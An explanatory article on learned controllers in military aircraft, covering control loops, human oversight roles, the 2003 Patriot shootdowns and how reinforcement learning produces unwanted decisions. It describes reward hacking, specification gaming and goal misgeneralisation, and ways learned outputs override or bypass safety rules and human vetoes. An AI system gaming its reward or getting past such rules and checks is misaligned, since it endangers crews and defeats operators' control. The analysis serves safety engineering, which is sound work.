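# Machine-learned components in safety-critical military control loops: conflicts with human rules and the methods for bounding them

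## Control loops, learned components and the rules people set for them

A machine-learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. In conventional automation, engineers write the logic by hand. Most weapons that steer or navigate for themselves have used hand-written logic. Chakour (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, a survey for the US Department of Defense, described the country's conventional weapons as "mostly automated systems that rely on a preprogrammed set of rules". Militaries and their suppliers have begun to replace parts of this hand-written logic with learned components, which may recognise a vehicle in a camera image or choose how a fighter aircraft turns to meet an opponent.

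People still set rules for the whole machine, from a maximum speed to the conditions under which it may fire. Engineers must make the learned component follow those rules, even though nobody wrote it line by line.

### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses its state, chooses an action and carries it out. A thermostat runs a slow loop, while a modern fighter runs several at once, some of them tens of times a second.

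Take an uncrewed aircraft, the wingman, that must join a crewed aircraft, the leader. Pilots call the manoeuvre a rejoin: the two start apart and end in formation. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, worked through the safety of exactly this task for a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash, with a neural network flying the wingman. (The "uncrewed" aircraft in their plan carries a safety pilot and a test engineer, since it only stands in for the real thing.)

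In each cycle of the loop, the wingman receives its own position, speed and heading, and the leader's. It uses these to compute its target position, at a set distance and angle behind the leader's tail. It compares that with its actual position, chooses a turn, a climb or a change of speed, and moves its control surfaces and throttle. By then both aircraft and the target position have moved, and the cycle starts again. Hobbs and colleagues count the rejoin as complete only when the wingman has stayed within a set tolerance of the target position for a minimum time.

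Control loops are also stacked, so the controller in one loop is the controlled process in the loop above it. The leader's pilot directs the wingman, the wingman's tactical software directs its flight controls, and the flight controls move the control surfaces.

### Where a learned component can sit

One place for a learned component is the sensing end of the loop, where it turns raw camera, radar or infrared data into a report that an aircraft is present, what type it is and how far away it is. The wingman in Have Leash does not need such a component because the two aircraft exchange position reports. If a wingman lost its data link, it might have to find the leader by camera, and everything later in the loop would then depend on the position supplied by a trained image recogniser.

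A learned component can also act as a controller, choosing the manoeuvre or tactic. The engineering literature often calls this the primary controller, and Hobbs and colleagues use a neural network in this role. The controller takes the positions and speeds as given and chooses whether to cut the corner, slow down or swing wide.

Low-level flight control sits below that. It converts "turn left at this rate" into movements of the ailerons, elevator and rudder, and keeps the aircraft stable while it turns. Engineers have long done this with conventional control theory. They can also train a network to do it, but they can use a learned controller at the level above without doing so.

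Some aircraft now flying have this division between upper and lower layers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, mission software from Collins Aerospace controlled a YFQ-42A, a prototype American uncrewed wingman, for more than four hours in February 2026. The software interpreted commands from an operator on the ground and directed the aircraft. Separate flight software had handled the type's automatic take-offs and landings.

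An aircraft can rejoin its leader autonomously without any learned components. Hobbs and colleagues cite Have Raider, a 2015 test project with the same rejoin task, whose controller used traditional control theory. If an autonomous rejoin goes wrong, the fault may lie in a trained network, in hand-written logic or in the pilot who was supposed to be watching, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

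### Reinforcement learning, and why nobody can read the result

Image recognisers usually learn from examples that people have labelled, while learned controllers more often come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each time step the software receives the *state* (for the wingman, where both aircraft are and how fast they are moving) and outputs an *action*, such as a turn. The simulator then returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. A designer might award points for time spent near the right spot and deduct them for flying through the leader's jet wash, the rough air behind its engine. The *policy*, written π, maps each state s to an action a. Over thousands to millions of simulated interactions, training adjusts π to make the expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, as high as possible. Hobbs and colleagues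 assume a common method that trains two neural networks together, an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates the reward to come.

The designer writes the scoring and the simulator. Nobody writes the manoeuvre.

Trained networks are harder to inspect than hand-written code. A hand-written rejoin routine might contain a line that commands a lower speed whenever the wingman's nose is less than 50 feet behind the leader's tail. A reviewer can find that line, check the number and trace its effects. A trained network has no such line. It computes an action by multiplying and adding its inputs, layer after layer, using a long list of numbers called weights. Even a toy network with ten inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and four outputs has 5,124 of them. An engineer can print every weight and still not see whether the aircraft will respect the 50 feet, because that behaviour,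 if the network has it, is spread across thousands of weights that also affect everything else the network does. Changing a few to correct a left turn may spoil a right turn. Researchers have tools for probing networks and can prove certain properties of small ones mathematically, but they cannot read a network the way they would read a program.

The number of situations an aircraft can meet limits how well testing can serve as a substitute. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of test hours.

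### Two programmes of 2025 and 2026

The clearest public case is Swedish. Helsing (2025), a German-based defence company, announced that its software agent Centaur had flown a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning against versions of itself (self-play), and it chose the fighter's manoeuvres in combat beyond visual range. Saab (2025) added that the 3 June flight set Centaur against a real Gripen D at varied starting distances and speeds, and that the testers also cut off data from the command system to see how the agent performed without it. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports a Helsing executive's estimate that the agent gained around 50 pilot-years of simulated experience in a few hours. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur. In announcing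 the flights, neither company gave a win rate or said how often the pilot had to take over. The flights therefore show that a learned controller can fly a front-line fighter through such scenarios, but not how well it does so.

The American programme is far larger and harder to classify. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, much as in the running example. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42 and FQ-44, and planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It is buying the mission software separately, from a pool of six companies. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November several of the jets flew in formation and carried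 out long-range air combat tactics under Hivemind, a software package from Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By the start of December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

Shield AI calls Hivemind an artificial intelligence system and, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, credits it with "rerouting around no‑fly zones" and completing missions without human intervention. Software can do both with or without learned components. The Air Force did not specify in its contract announcement which parts of any vendor's product are learned. Until someone does, it is safer to treat the presence of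 learned components in these aircraft as likely but not proven.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule here means any limit or instruction people set for the system. Whether an automatic safeguard can enforce a rule depends largely on whether the rule can be reduced to a quantity that a sensor can measure.

Physical limits are the easiest rules to check. An aircraft will stall if it flies too slowly or pitches its nose too high for its speed, and turning too hard may injure the pilot or bend the wings. The test aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues considered can monitor airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, load factor (the "g" of a turn), roll rate and the movement of each control surface. When a value crosses its limit, control is taken from the experimental software.

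Geographic and separation limits keep the aircraft inside some areas, outside others and away from other aircraft. Engineers can draw a geofence as a polygon on the map, as a rectangle of latitude and longitude or as a distance from a point. The rule against hitting the leader is just as plain:

distance between the two aircraft − minimum safe distance ≥ 0

Hobbs and colleagues add finer rules for the last part of the rejoin. Within 500 feet of the leader, measured horizontally, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail and no higher than the leader. Between 300 and 100 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. The wingman should also keep 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the past minute, to avoid the jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues treat these rules as soft safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced,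 because a quick pass through jet wash may do no harm, while lingering there can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. During training, such a preference can become a soft constraint in a narrower sense, a penalty that the learned controller can trade off against other gains.

All of these rules are calculations on positions and speeds, so compliance is measurable as long as the positions are right. A satellite-navigation dropout or a broken data link undermines them at once. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the jet-wash rule. The line behind the leader is a simplified stand-in for the disturbed air, so an aircraft can keep its 50 feet from the line and still hit turbulence that has drifted. Geofences are also simplifications, because the reason to stay out of another country's airspace may be that an intrusion could look like aggression, which a position sensor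 can't detect.

Some mission instructions, such as "Join on the leader's left and hold there", can be specified geometrically, but others depend on what people expect. Hobbs and colleagues' list of conditions that could lead to an accident includes a wingman that manoeuvres in a way the leader does not expect and a wingman whose movements force the leader off course. To detect the first, a machine would need information about what the leader's pilot expected. This expectation is part of operator intent, which covers what the responsible human wants to happen and wants to avoid, including what was never written down.

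Conditions on the use of force require the most judgement. Have Leash has none, since its planners assume an uncontested environment. An armed wingman would operate under the law of armed conflict and under rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when and against whom it may fire. Some conditions are simple to check, such as whether an authorisation has arrived or whether the target lies inside an approved zone. Judging whether a contact is hostile requires inference from incomplete evidence. No instrument measures whether a person is trying to surrender, or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. A learned component can be trained to output a number for such questions, which may be useful, but the number is an estimate of a human judgement and can be wrong in ways a speed reading cannot.

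### In, on and out of the loop

Someone has to exercise that judgement, and the usual terms describe that person's role. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take an action until the person approves or performs it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines related distinctions in its own terms, but the wider vocabulary remains unsettled. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

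The terms make most sense when applied to one function at a time. In the Gripen flights, the pilot switched Centaur on, let it manoeuvre and could take back control at any moment, so the pilot was on the loop for flying. For the simulated missile shots, Centaur gave a cue to fire and left the shot to the pilot, so the pilot was in the loop.

Whether these positions are meaningful depends on how fast the loop runs. With a human in the loop, each action must wait for that person's approval. A long-range missile shot can often be delayed by a few seconds, but an aircraft elevator that needs correcting fifty times a second cannot wait that long, so no one proposes that a person approve each movement.

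A human on the loop must notice the problem, decide and act, and the aircraft must respond, before the harm is done. Suppose the wingman is 500 feet from the leader. At a closing speed of 10 feet per second, the safety pilot has 50 seconds before the aircraft meet. At 100 feet per second, the pilot has five. If the pilot needs two seconds to react and the aircraft needs two more to change its path, the margin is one second. For a remote operator, the data link delay would use up some of that margin. Hobbs and colleagues also consider that the pilot may be distracted by the automation's behaviour, have too much to do, or have blacked out in a hard turn.

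If no human can intervene, every rule that matters has to be built into the machine from the start. A loop that runs fifty times a second takes five hundred actions in ten seconds, so a supervisor who needs longer than that to understand what is going wrong is only nominally on the loop.

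## What it means for a learned decision to override or bypass a rule

"Override" usually refers to a person taking control back from a machine, but it can also mean that a trained network's command takes precedence over a limit people set. A network can also defeat the purpose of a limit without breaking it, which requires a different fix.

An *override* occurs when the learned output prevails over a rule that is active and applies. A *bypass* occurs when the harm the rule was meant to prevent happens even though the rule stays in force and the system never registers a breach.

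### Which command reaches the controls

An override depends on authority, which engineers can define without reference to anyone's intentions. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) say that X has authority over a resource, such as an aircraft's elevator, with respect to Y if X can control the resource to Y's detriment. The three strengths of authority are *access*, which lets X use the resource; *pre-emptability*, which lets X take it from Y; and a *control guarantee*, which prevents Y from taking it back. Because authority is relative, the wingman's network may be able to take the flight controls from the route planner but not from the safety pilot.

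If each side can pre-empt the other, they can keep taking control back indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais consider inefficient or even dangerous. Robot designers call this "conflict for control". According to *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), one remedy is to transfer control only if the party that did not request the transfer consents.

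The word "override" can fairly be criticized because it suggests defiance. A manager who overrides a subordinate knows what the subordinate wants and decides against it, whereas a network multiplies and adds numbers. Saying that a network overrode a geofence can also draw attention away from the engineers who decided which command would take precedence.

"Override" describes which signal reaches the actuator, the device that moves the control surface. A selector receives two commands and passes one of them on. An investigator can establish which one from the recorded data, without assuming that the network wants anything. A person or a committee will have set the selector's order of priority. Words such as "refuse" and "disobey" are still open to objection because they imply that the machine has intentions.

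### Four ways past a rule

A measurable rule can be written as g(x, a) ≥ 0, where x is the true situation, a is the commanded action, and g is the margin left before the limit, such as the distance to the leader minus the minimum safe distance. The aircraft has only an estimate of x, written x̂, which its sensors and software produce, so it checks whether g(x̂, a) ≥ 0.

In the first case, the *outranked rule*, the check fails, g(x̂, a) < 0, but the learned command is carried out anyway. Suppose a wingman has a geofence along a border, and its designers have given a learned "protect the leader" function priority over the fence. A missile threatens the leader, the network commands a turn across the border, the fence logic commands a turn back, and the selector passes on the network's command. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses a similar wingman, one that leaves its mission to deal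 with an imminent threat to the crewed aircraft, to argue that whether a human is "in the loop" depends on how one draws the loop. The selector's priorities are the same however the loop is drawn. Of the four cases, only the outranked rule is always an override, and a control guarantee for the fence would prevent it. The extreme form is a rule that exists only as a soft constraint, a penalty in training, because then nothing in flight compares the network's command with the rule.

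A rule with a control guarantee can still fail if its input comes from the learned component. Suppose the wingman must stay at least 200 feet from the leader, but has lost its data link and relies on a trained image recogniser to estimate the distance. If the recogniser estimates 400 feet when the true distance is 150, the check computes a margin of 200 feet and lets the wingman close in, although the true margin is minus 50. In symbols, g(x̂, a) ≥ 0 while g(x, a) < 0. An outside observer would say that the wingman had broken the rule. This counts as a bypass because the system detects no breach, and giving the rule higher priority would not help.

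A learned decision can cause harm even when its facts are right and it passes every check, because there is a *gap in the rules*. The wingman keeps its distance, stays behind the leader's tail and avoids the jet wash, but it settles on the leader's left, the side to which the leader's pilot must break away if a missile appears. No rule required it to leave the leader an escape route. Engineers can add that rule after the first bad flight, but they can't list every such rule in advance.

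The last is the *late veto*, in which a human has the right to stop the action and a working stop switch, but the harm is complete before the human can stop it. If the wingman turns towards the leader from 150 feet and closes at 100 feet per second, the safety pilot has a second and a half to react, less than the two seconds assumed earlier. Acting before the pilot can respond bypasses the rule "the pilot may stop any manoeuvre", but overrides the rule "no manoeuvre without the pilot's approval". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses whether a human should count as controlling an imagined weapon that chooses its specific target and leaves very little time to veto the attack.

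The interval can be very short. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly Super Hornets in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those aboard mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship fired both shots between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and the first hit. A call of "Stop shooting at us" went out on a voice circuit after the shooting had begun.

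### Faults, attacks, mistakes and ordinary software

These four routes describe how an action gets past a rule, but not what causes it to. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023), an introduction to conflicts between humans and AI, lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage as causes. An accident can have one of these causes and also follow one of the four routes. The paper also separates conflicts over what the human and the AI observe from conflicts over how they interpret it and what they do about it.

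If the wingman drifts too close to its leader because its rudder has jammed, that is a component failure, and the network may have commanded the correct turn. A new rudder of the same design would fix the problem, whereas a fresh copy of a badly trained network would make the same bad decision. An enemy who jams or fakes the navigation signal is a hostile cause outside the system. If the enemy instead paints a pattern on an aircraft to fool the image recogniser, an inquiry should record the event as both enemy interference and a rule fed by the learned component.

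Judging an action to be operator error requires a standard to compare it with. A pilot who enters a separation of 50 feet instead of 500 has plainly made an error. But Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) warn in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* that the procedures used to judge "human error" are not always defined, and that operators sometimes adapt them into safer ones. They prefer to look for conflict, which an observer can identify without first deciding who was right.

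Conventional automation is easy to confuse with a learned decision because hand-written software can also take all four routes. Tessier and Dehais give the cruise missile as an example of an automatic weapon, and people have made every choice for it before launch. When such software does harm, investigators can ask the programmer who wrote the responsible line why it is there.

The causes are hard to tell apart from a distance. When the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion first fell on a Patriot air-defence battery. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had launched the missiles by accident.

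### The letter, the purpose and the background

A decision can be called a bypass only in relation to the rule's purpose, which depends on what the operator intended, including what nobody wrote down. The intent behind an instruction has three layers.

The order "Join on the leader's left and hold there" has a letter, a purpose and a background. The letter is the position to hold. The purpose might be to have the wingman's radar cover the left, where the pilot expects trouble. If the trouble turns up on the right, a wingman that holds its place follows the letter and fails the purpose. The background is everything the pilot would not think to mention, such as that the wingman should not hold position into a hillside, burn the fuel it needs to get home, or stay on the leader's left after the leader has ejected. A human wingman knows these things from training and common sense. A learned controller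 has only what its designers put into the reward, the simulator and the data, and because the background can't be listed in full, they will always have left something out.

The designer's intentions may also differ from the operator's. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) tell analysts to ask at every exchange between human and machine whether the person means to use the output as the designer intended. A word such as "ready" can mean different things to the engineer who built a launcher and the officer who gives the order, and a pilot died in 2003 after a mismatch of this kind.

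### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries into these incidents are detailed enough to test the definitions on, although Patriot's software at the time had no learned component and sorted radar tracks by criteria that people had programmed.

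The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the small hours of 23 March local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew of the Patriot battery saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and complied with their rules of engagement.

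The crew lacked the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and they reached headquarters by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working on its own, not that a machine was deciding. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Board named eight contributory factors, including the airspace routing and the crew's training to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, if the crew had waited.

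U.S. Central Command's investigation put more weight on the British transponder. It blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries found that nobody broke the rules of engagement.

The loss of the Tornado was therefore a case of bypass, because the rule depended on information from the component it was supposed to restrain. The rule allowed fire against an attacking anti-radiation missile, and that component had identified the Tornado as one. A human made the decision to fire. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output. The Patriot crew could allow the output, but with one symbol, no IFF reply and a minute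 to decide, they had very little basis for challenging it.

The Navy F/A-18 that Patriot missiles destroyed near Karbala on 2 April is harder to classify because the accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked it as a missile track. Another battery reached the same conclusion seconds later. The reports seemed to confirm one another, so everyone grew more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

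*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they ordered units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a human stops it, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

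On Hawley's account, the rules had a gap. The officer's standby order worked as written, changing the launcher status. Its purpose was to prepare, and it was given on the assumption that another human decision would come before a launch, but nothing in the procedure required one. On Central Command's account, the centre ordered the shot on a false identification, and the case looks much more like the Tornado. Hawley's account seems the better explanation, because Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry and because it explains how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open. Central Command's full report might change that.

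Patriot crews could still veto an engagement after launch, since they can abort a missile in flight. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What a learned classifier would have changed

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that operational tests had exposed the misclassification problem before the war. Patriot's developers pursued fixes such as more artificial intelligence, but operator training never covered the weakness.

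A learned classifier might well have saved the Tornado. The RAF Board found the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles far too broad, because the programmers had based them on many kinds of missile from around the world. A network trained on enough examples of descending fighters and of the missiles Iraq had could have distinguished between them more accurately. It could also have shown the Patriot crew a low confidence score, which might have persuaded them to wait. But the Board's remedy was to tighten the criteria to the known Iraqi threat, which programmers can do by hand.

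Even a low error rate was dangerous because friendly sorties far outnumbered missile engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Two friendly aircraft were shot down, or about one per 20,000 sorties. A learned replacement that mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would seem very accurate, but it would have hit about four aircraft if each mistake led to a shot.

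A better classifier would not have repaired a transponder, loaded missing codes or delivered a communications set from the United States. Nor would it have given the crew more than a minute or changed what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Radar interference can produce a track with no aircraft behind it, and a network that had not been trained on such tracks could have labelled one with great confidence. The rule of engagement would still have depended on the machine's label. The investigators would also have lost the programmed criteria, which the RAF Board was able to examine and found too broad.

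The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, which the Army had trained operators to trust, suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Board called for more operator oversight and control. Whether operators can use such control depends on how well they keep up with the machine.

### When human and machine decide at different speeds

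Larwood and colleagues model the human and the machine as two separate cycles, each of which observes, orients, decides and acts, possibly at very different rates. Problems arise where the cycles exchange information. In their hypothetical control tower, an AI recommends a landing order for aircraft, but the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand. The controller may start to ignore it or accept it without understanding it, and the researchers count both as failures.

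One common remedy is to make the machine wait for a person's consent. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, contrast management by consent, which keeps a person in the loop, with management by exception, which leaves the person on the loop. They favour consent because it keeps people engaged, but they exempt situations in which there is almost no time to respond. The remedy is therefore unavailable in the situations where a veto is most likely to come too late.

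People are also slower to step in when they have had less to do. In a simulated air traffic control task, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that participants with less automation resolved the conflicts it missed faster than participants with more. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a related effect. The machine keeps control while the expected benefit of a human takeover is below a threshold H/p, where p is the human's propensity to override. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the threshold triples, so a tired or trusting operator lets a failing system run longer than an alert one would.

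### When a protective rule defeats the operator

A rule can also override an operator's command. Dehais and colleagues created this conflict in an experiment with a real ground robot and thirteen French defence staff who had experience operating robots. Each participant steered the robot up to a target to read a message on it. Partway through, the experimenters sent a false low-battery signal, which triggered a safety procedure that drove the robot back to base. Moving the joystick overrode the robot's self-driving mode, which resumed when the operator let go.

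All thirteen had practised this emergency and knew that they should let the robot go. Nine of them kept trying to read the target. None of the nine looked at the battery indicator, and all said afterwards that they had noticed neither the warning nor the other changes on the screen. They spent 95 per cent of the time looking at the video picture, against 82 per cent for the four who let the robot go. Their heart rates averaged about 17 beats a minute above rest, against 3 for the others. The group was small and the experimenters had picked the worst possible moment for the alarm, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in service. It does show that trained people can work against a protective rule without knowing that it has been triggered. A companion study, *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested whether removing information from the display would help operators break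 their fixation.

The procedure kept the operators from reading the target, which they wanted to do at the time. But it served their considered intent, because they had understood before the run that a robot with a low battery should come home. People generally want a protective rule to put their considered intent ahead of their wish of the moment. For much the same reason, fighter pilots accept a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground.

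Guaranteeing that a rule is always obeyed does harm in situations that the people who wrote it would have wanted to exempt. For example, a missile may be chasing a wingman whose only escape is a turn that brings it within 200 feet of its leader for a second. If the control system guarantees a separation rule, it blocks the turn and the wingman is lost. If the designers let a learned controller override the rule in emergencies, they save that wingman, but they also accept that the controller will sometimes mistake a normal situation for an emergency and break the rule.

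After the second shooting, the U.S. Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot batteries, imposed a protective rule of this kind. It barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. The rule protected friendly aircraft but made the batteries close to useless for their main job, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Hawley concludes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

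## How training produces decisions the operator did not want

A neural network flying a wingman aircraft may command a turn that brings it too close to the lead aircraft even when nothing has malfunctioned, because similar turns may have raised its score in the simulator. The designer may have left out of the score something the operator cares about, or rewarded the wrong thing. The network may also have learned a goal that scored perfectly in training but leads to bad decisions in other conditions.

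### What the score leaves out

Researchers speak of *reward misspecification* when a reward fails to capture what people want, and the plainest form is an omission. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, trained a neural network to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it. The simulated target has 99 points on its surface, and training pushed the network to maximise

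reward = 0.1 × points inspected − 0.1 × fuel used

Fuel here means the total change in velocity in metres per second, so seeing one more point is worth as much as saving 1 m/s. The formula has no term for colliding with the target. Suppose one route stays well clear of the target, covers all 99 points and uses 12 m/s, for a reward of 9.9 − 1.2 = 8.7. A tighter route covers the same points with 10 m/s but collides with the target. If the simulator lets the flight continue after the collision, the tighter route scores 9.9 − 1.0 = 8.9, and training will favour it.

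Dunlap and colleagues deliberately left their safety limits out of training. A separate safety filter enforces them in operation, so the network only has to learn the inspection. Engineers can also run such a filter during training. Such an omission does little harm as long as something else enforces the missing rule, but it becomes dangerous when the designers don't know what they have omitted.

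### What the score rewards by mistake

A designer can also include the right factor in the training score but measure it badly. The network then gets a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Researchers call this *specification gaming*.

Training produces unwanted decisions partly because the reward designers care about is often too rare to learn from. In a simulated dogfight, an untrained network almost never gets its aircraft's nose onto the opponent at gun range, so it may never receive a point. Designers usually respond with *reward shaping*, which adds points for intermediate steps. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, which describes a 2020 contest in simulated air combat, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended".

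Suppose that in the rejoin the designer awards 10 points each time the wingman enters the zone around its target position. Early in training, a wingman that drifts out of the zone and re-enters it collects 20 points, while one that enters and stays collects 10. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to the higher score more likely. After many thousands of flights, the wingman loops in and out six times for 60 points and never settles into formation. The designer can fix this by deducting 10 points whenever the wingman leaves the zone, so that a loop earns nothing, but only after someone notices the looping.

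DeMay and colleagues prefer to avoid shaping by using a curriculum, in which the network masters an easy version of the task before harder ones. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) used both a curriculum and a great deal of shaping for Lockheed Martin's entry in the same contest, which they describe in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They considered shaping necessary because the simulator ran slowly and its own reward was sparse. A curriculum leaves fewer hand-written reward terms to exploit, but the final score can still be an incomplete description of what the operator wants.

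### An aim that only matched in training

Even a correct reward can produce the wrong aim. Suppose the designer scores the rejoin correctly, giving points only for holding position on the leader, but the leader is the only other aircraft in every simulated flight. "Hold position on the leader" and "hold position on the nearest aircraft" then earn identical scores. Training compares policies only by their scores, so it cannot favour the one the designer wanted. If the wingman has learned the second rule, it will leave the leader on a real mission when another aircraft comes closer, and hold position on that aircraft instead.

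This is *goal misgeneralisation*. If J is the average reward, π₁ the policy the designer wanted and π₂ the one the network learned, then

J(π₁) = J(π₂) in training, but J(π₁) > J(π₂) in use

The fault arose because training never included a third aircraft. The reward would have penalized the wingman if one had appeared. The wingman perceived the positions of both aircraft correctly and flew well, so test pilots would see a competent rejoin on every flight until a third aircraft turned up. This makes the fault harder to find than clumsy flying.

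The designer can remove the coincidence by putting extra aircraft into half of the simulated flights, but only after suspecting it. Pope and colleagues listed random variation of the simulator among their next steps. This helps with coincidences nobody has thought of, but it can't vary anything the simulator doesn't contain.

### The price of breaking a rule

When the reward omits a rule, the natural response is to add a penalty for breaking it, which makes the rule a soft constraint. Suppose a fighter must keep a required distance from its opponent, and that it wins 60 per cent of simulated engagements when it keeps the distance and 75 per cent when it ignores the rule. Suppose also that the reward deducts p points for each engagement with a breach.

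| Points for a win | Average score, keeping the distance | Average score, ignoring it | Breaking the rule pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 75 − p | p is below 15 |
| 200 | 120 | 150 − p | p is below 30 |

In general, breaking the rule increases the expected reward whenever p is less than the value of a win multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning that breaking it brings.

A soft constraint penalises a breach of a rule but does not forbid it, so the penalty stops working if the gain from a breach grows too large. With a penalty of 20 points and wins worth 100, training produces a network that keeps its distance. If someone later doubles the value of a win, perhaps to make the aircraft more aggressive, the same penalty no longer deters a breach. This also happens if a new tactic raises the win rate without the rule to 85 per cent, because the penalty needed to deter a breach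 then rises from 15 to 25 points.

The designer could set a very large penalty for breaking a rule. At 10,000 points per breach, the network never gains by breaking a rule deliberately. But a manoeuvre with a 1 per cent risk of an accidental breach then carries an average penalty of 100 points, as much as a win is worth, so the network learns to avoid combat.

Lockheed's agent shows the same trade inside a real reward. It used one network, the policy selector, to switch between three others. The contest had a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost. Pope and colleagues added a penalty that began to bite somewhat higher up. With h as the height in feet, the selector lost

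4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1300)/20))]

points at each step. This comes to almost nothing at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and 3.97 at 1,200. At each step with its nose on the opponent at a good range, the selector gained about 5 points. An aircraft aiming its gun at 1,200 feet therefore came out about a point ahead, and the reward favoured low flying whenever that brought a shot.

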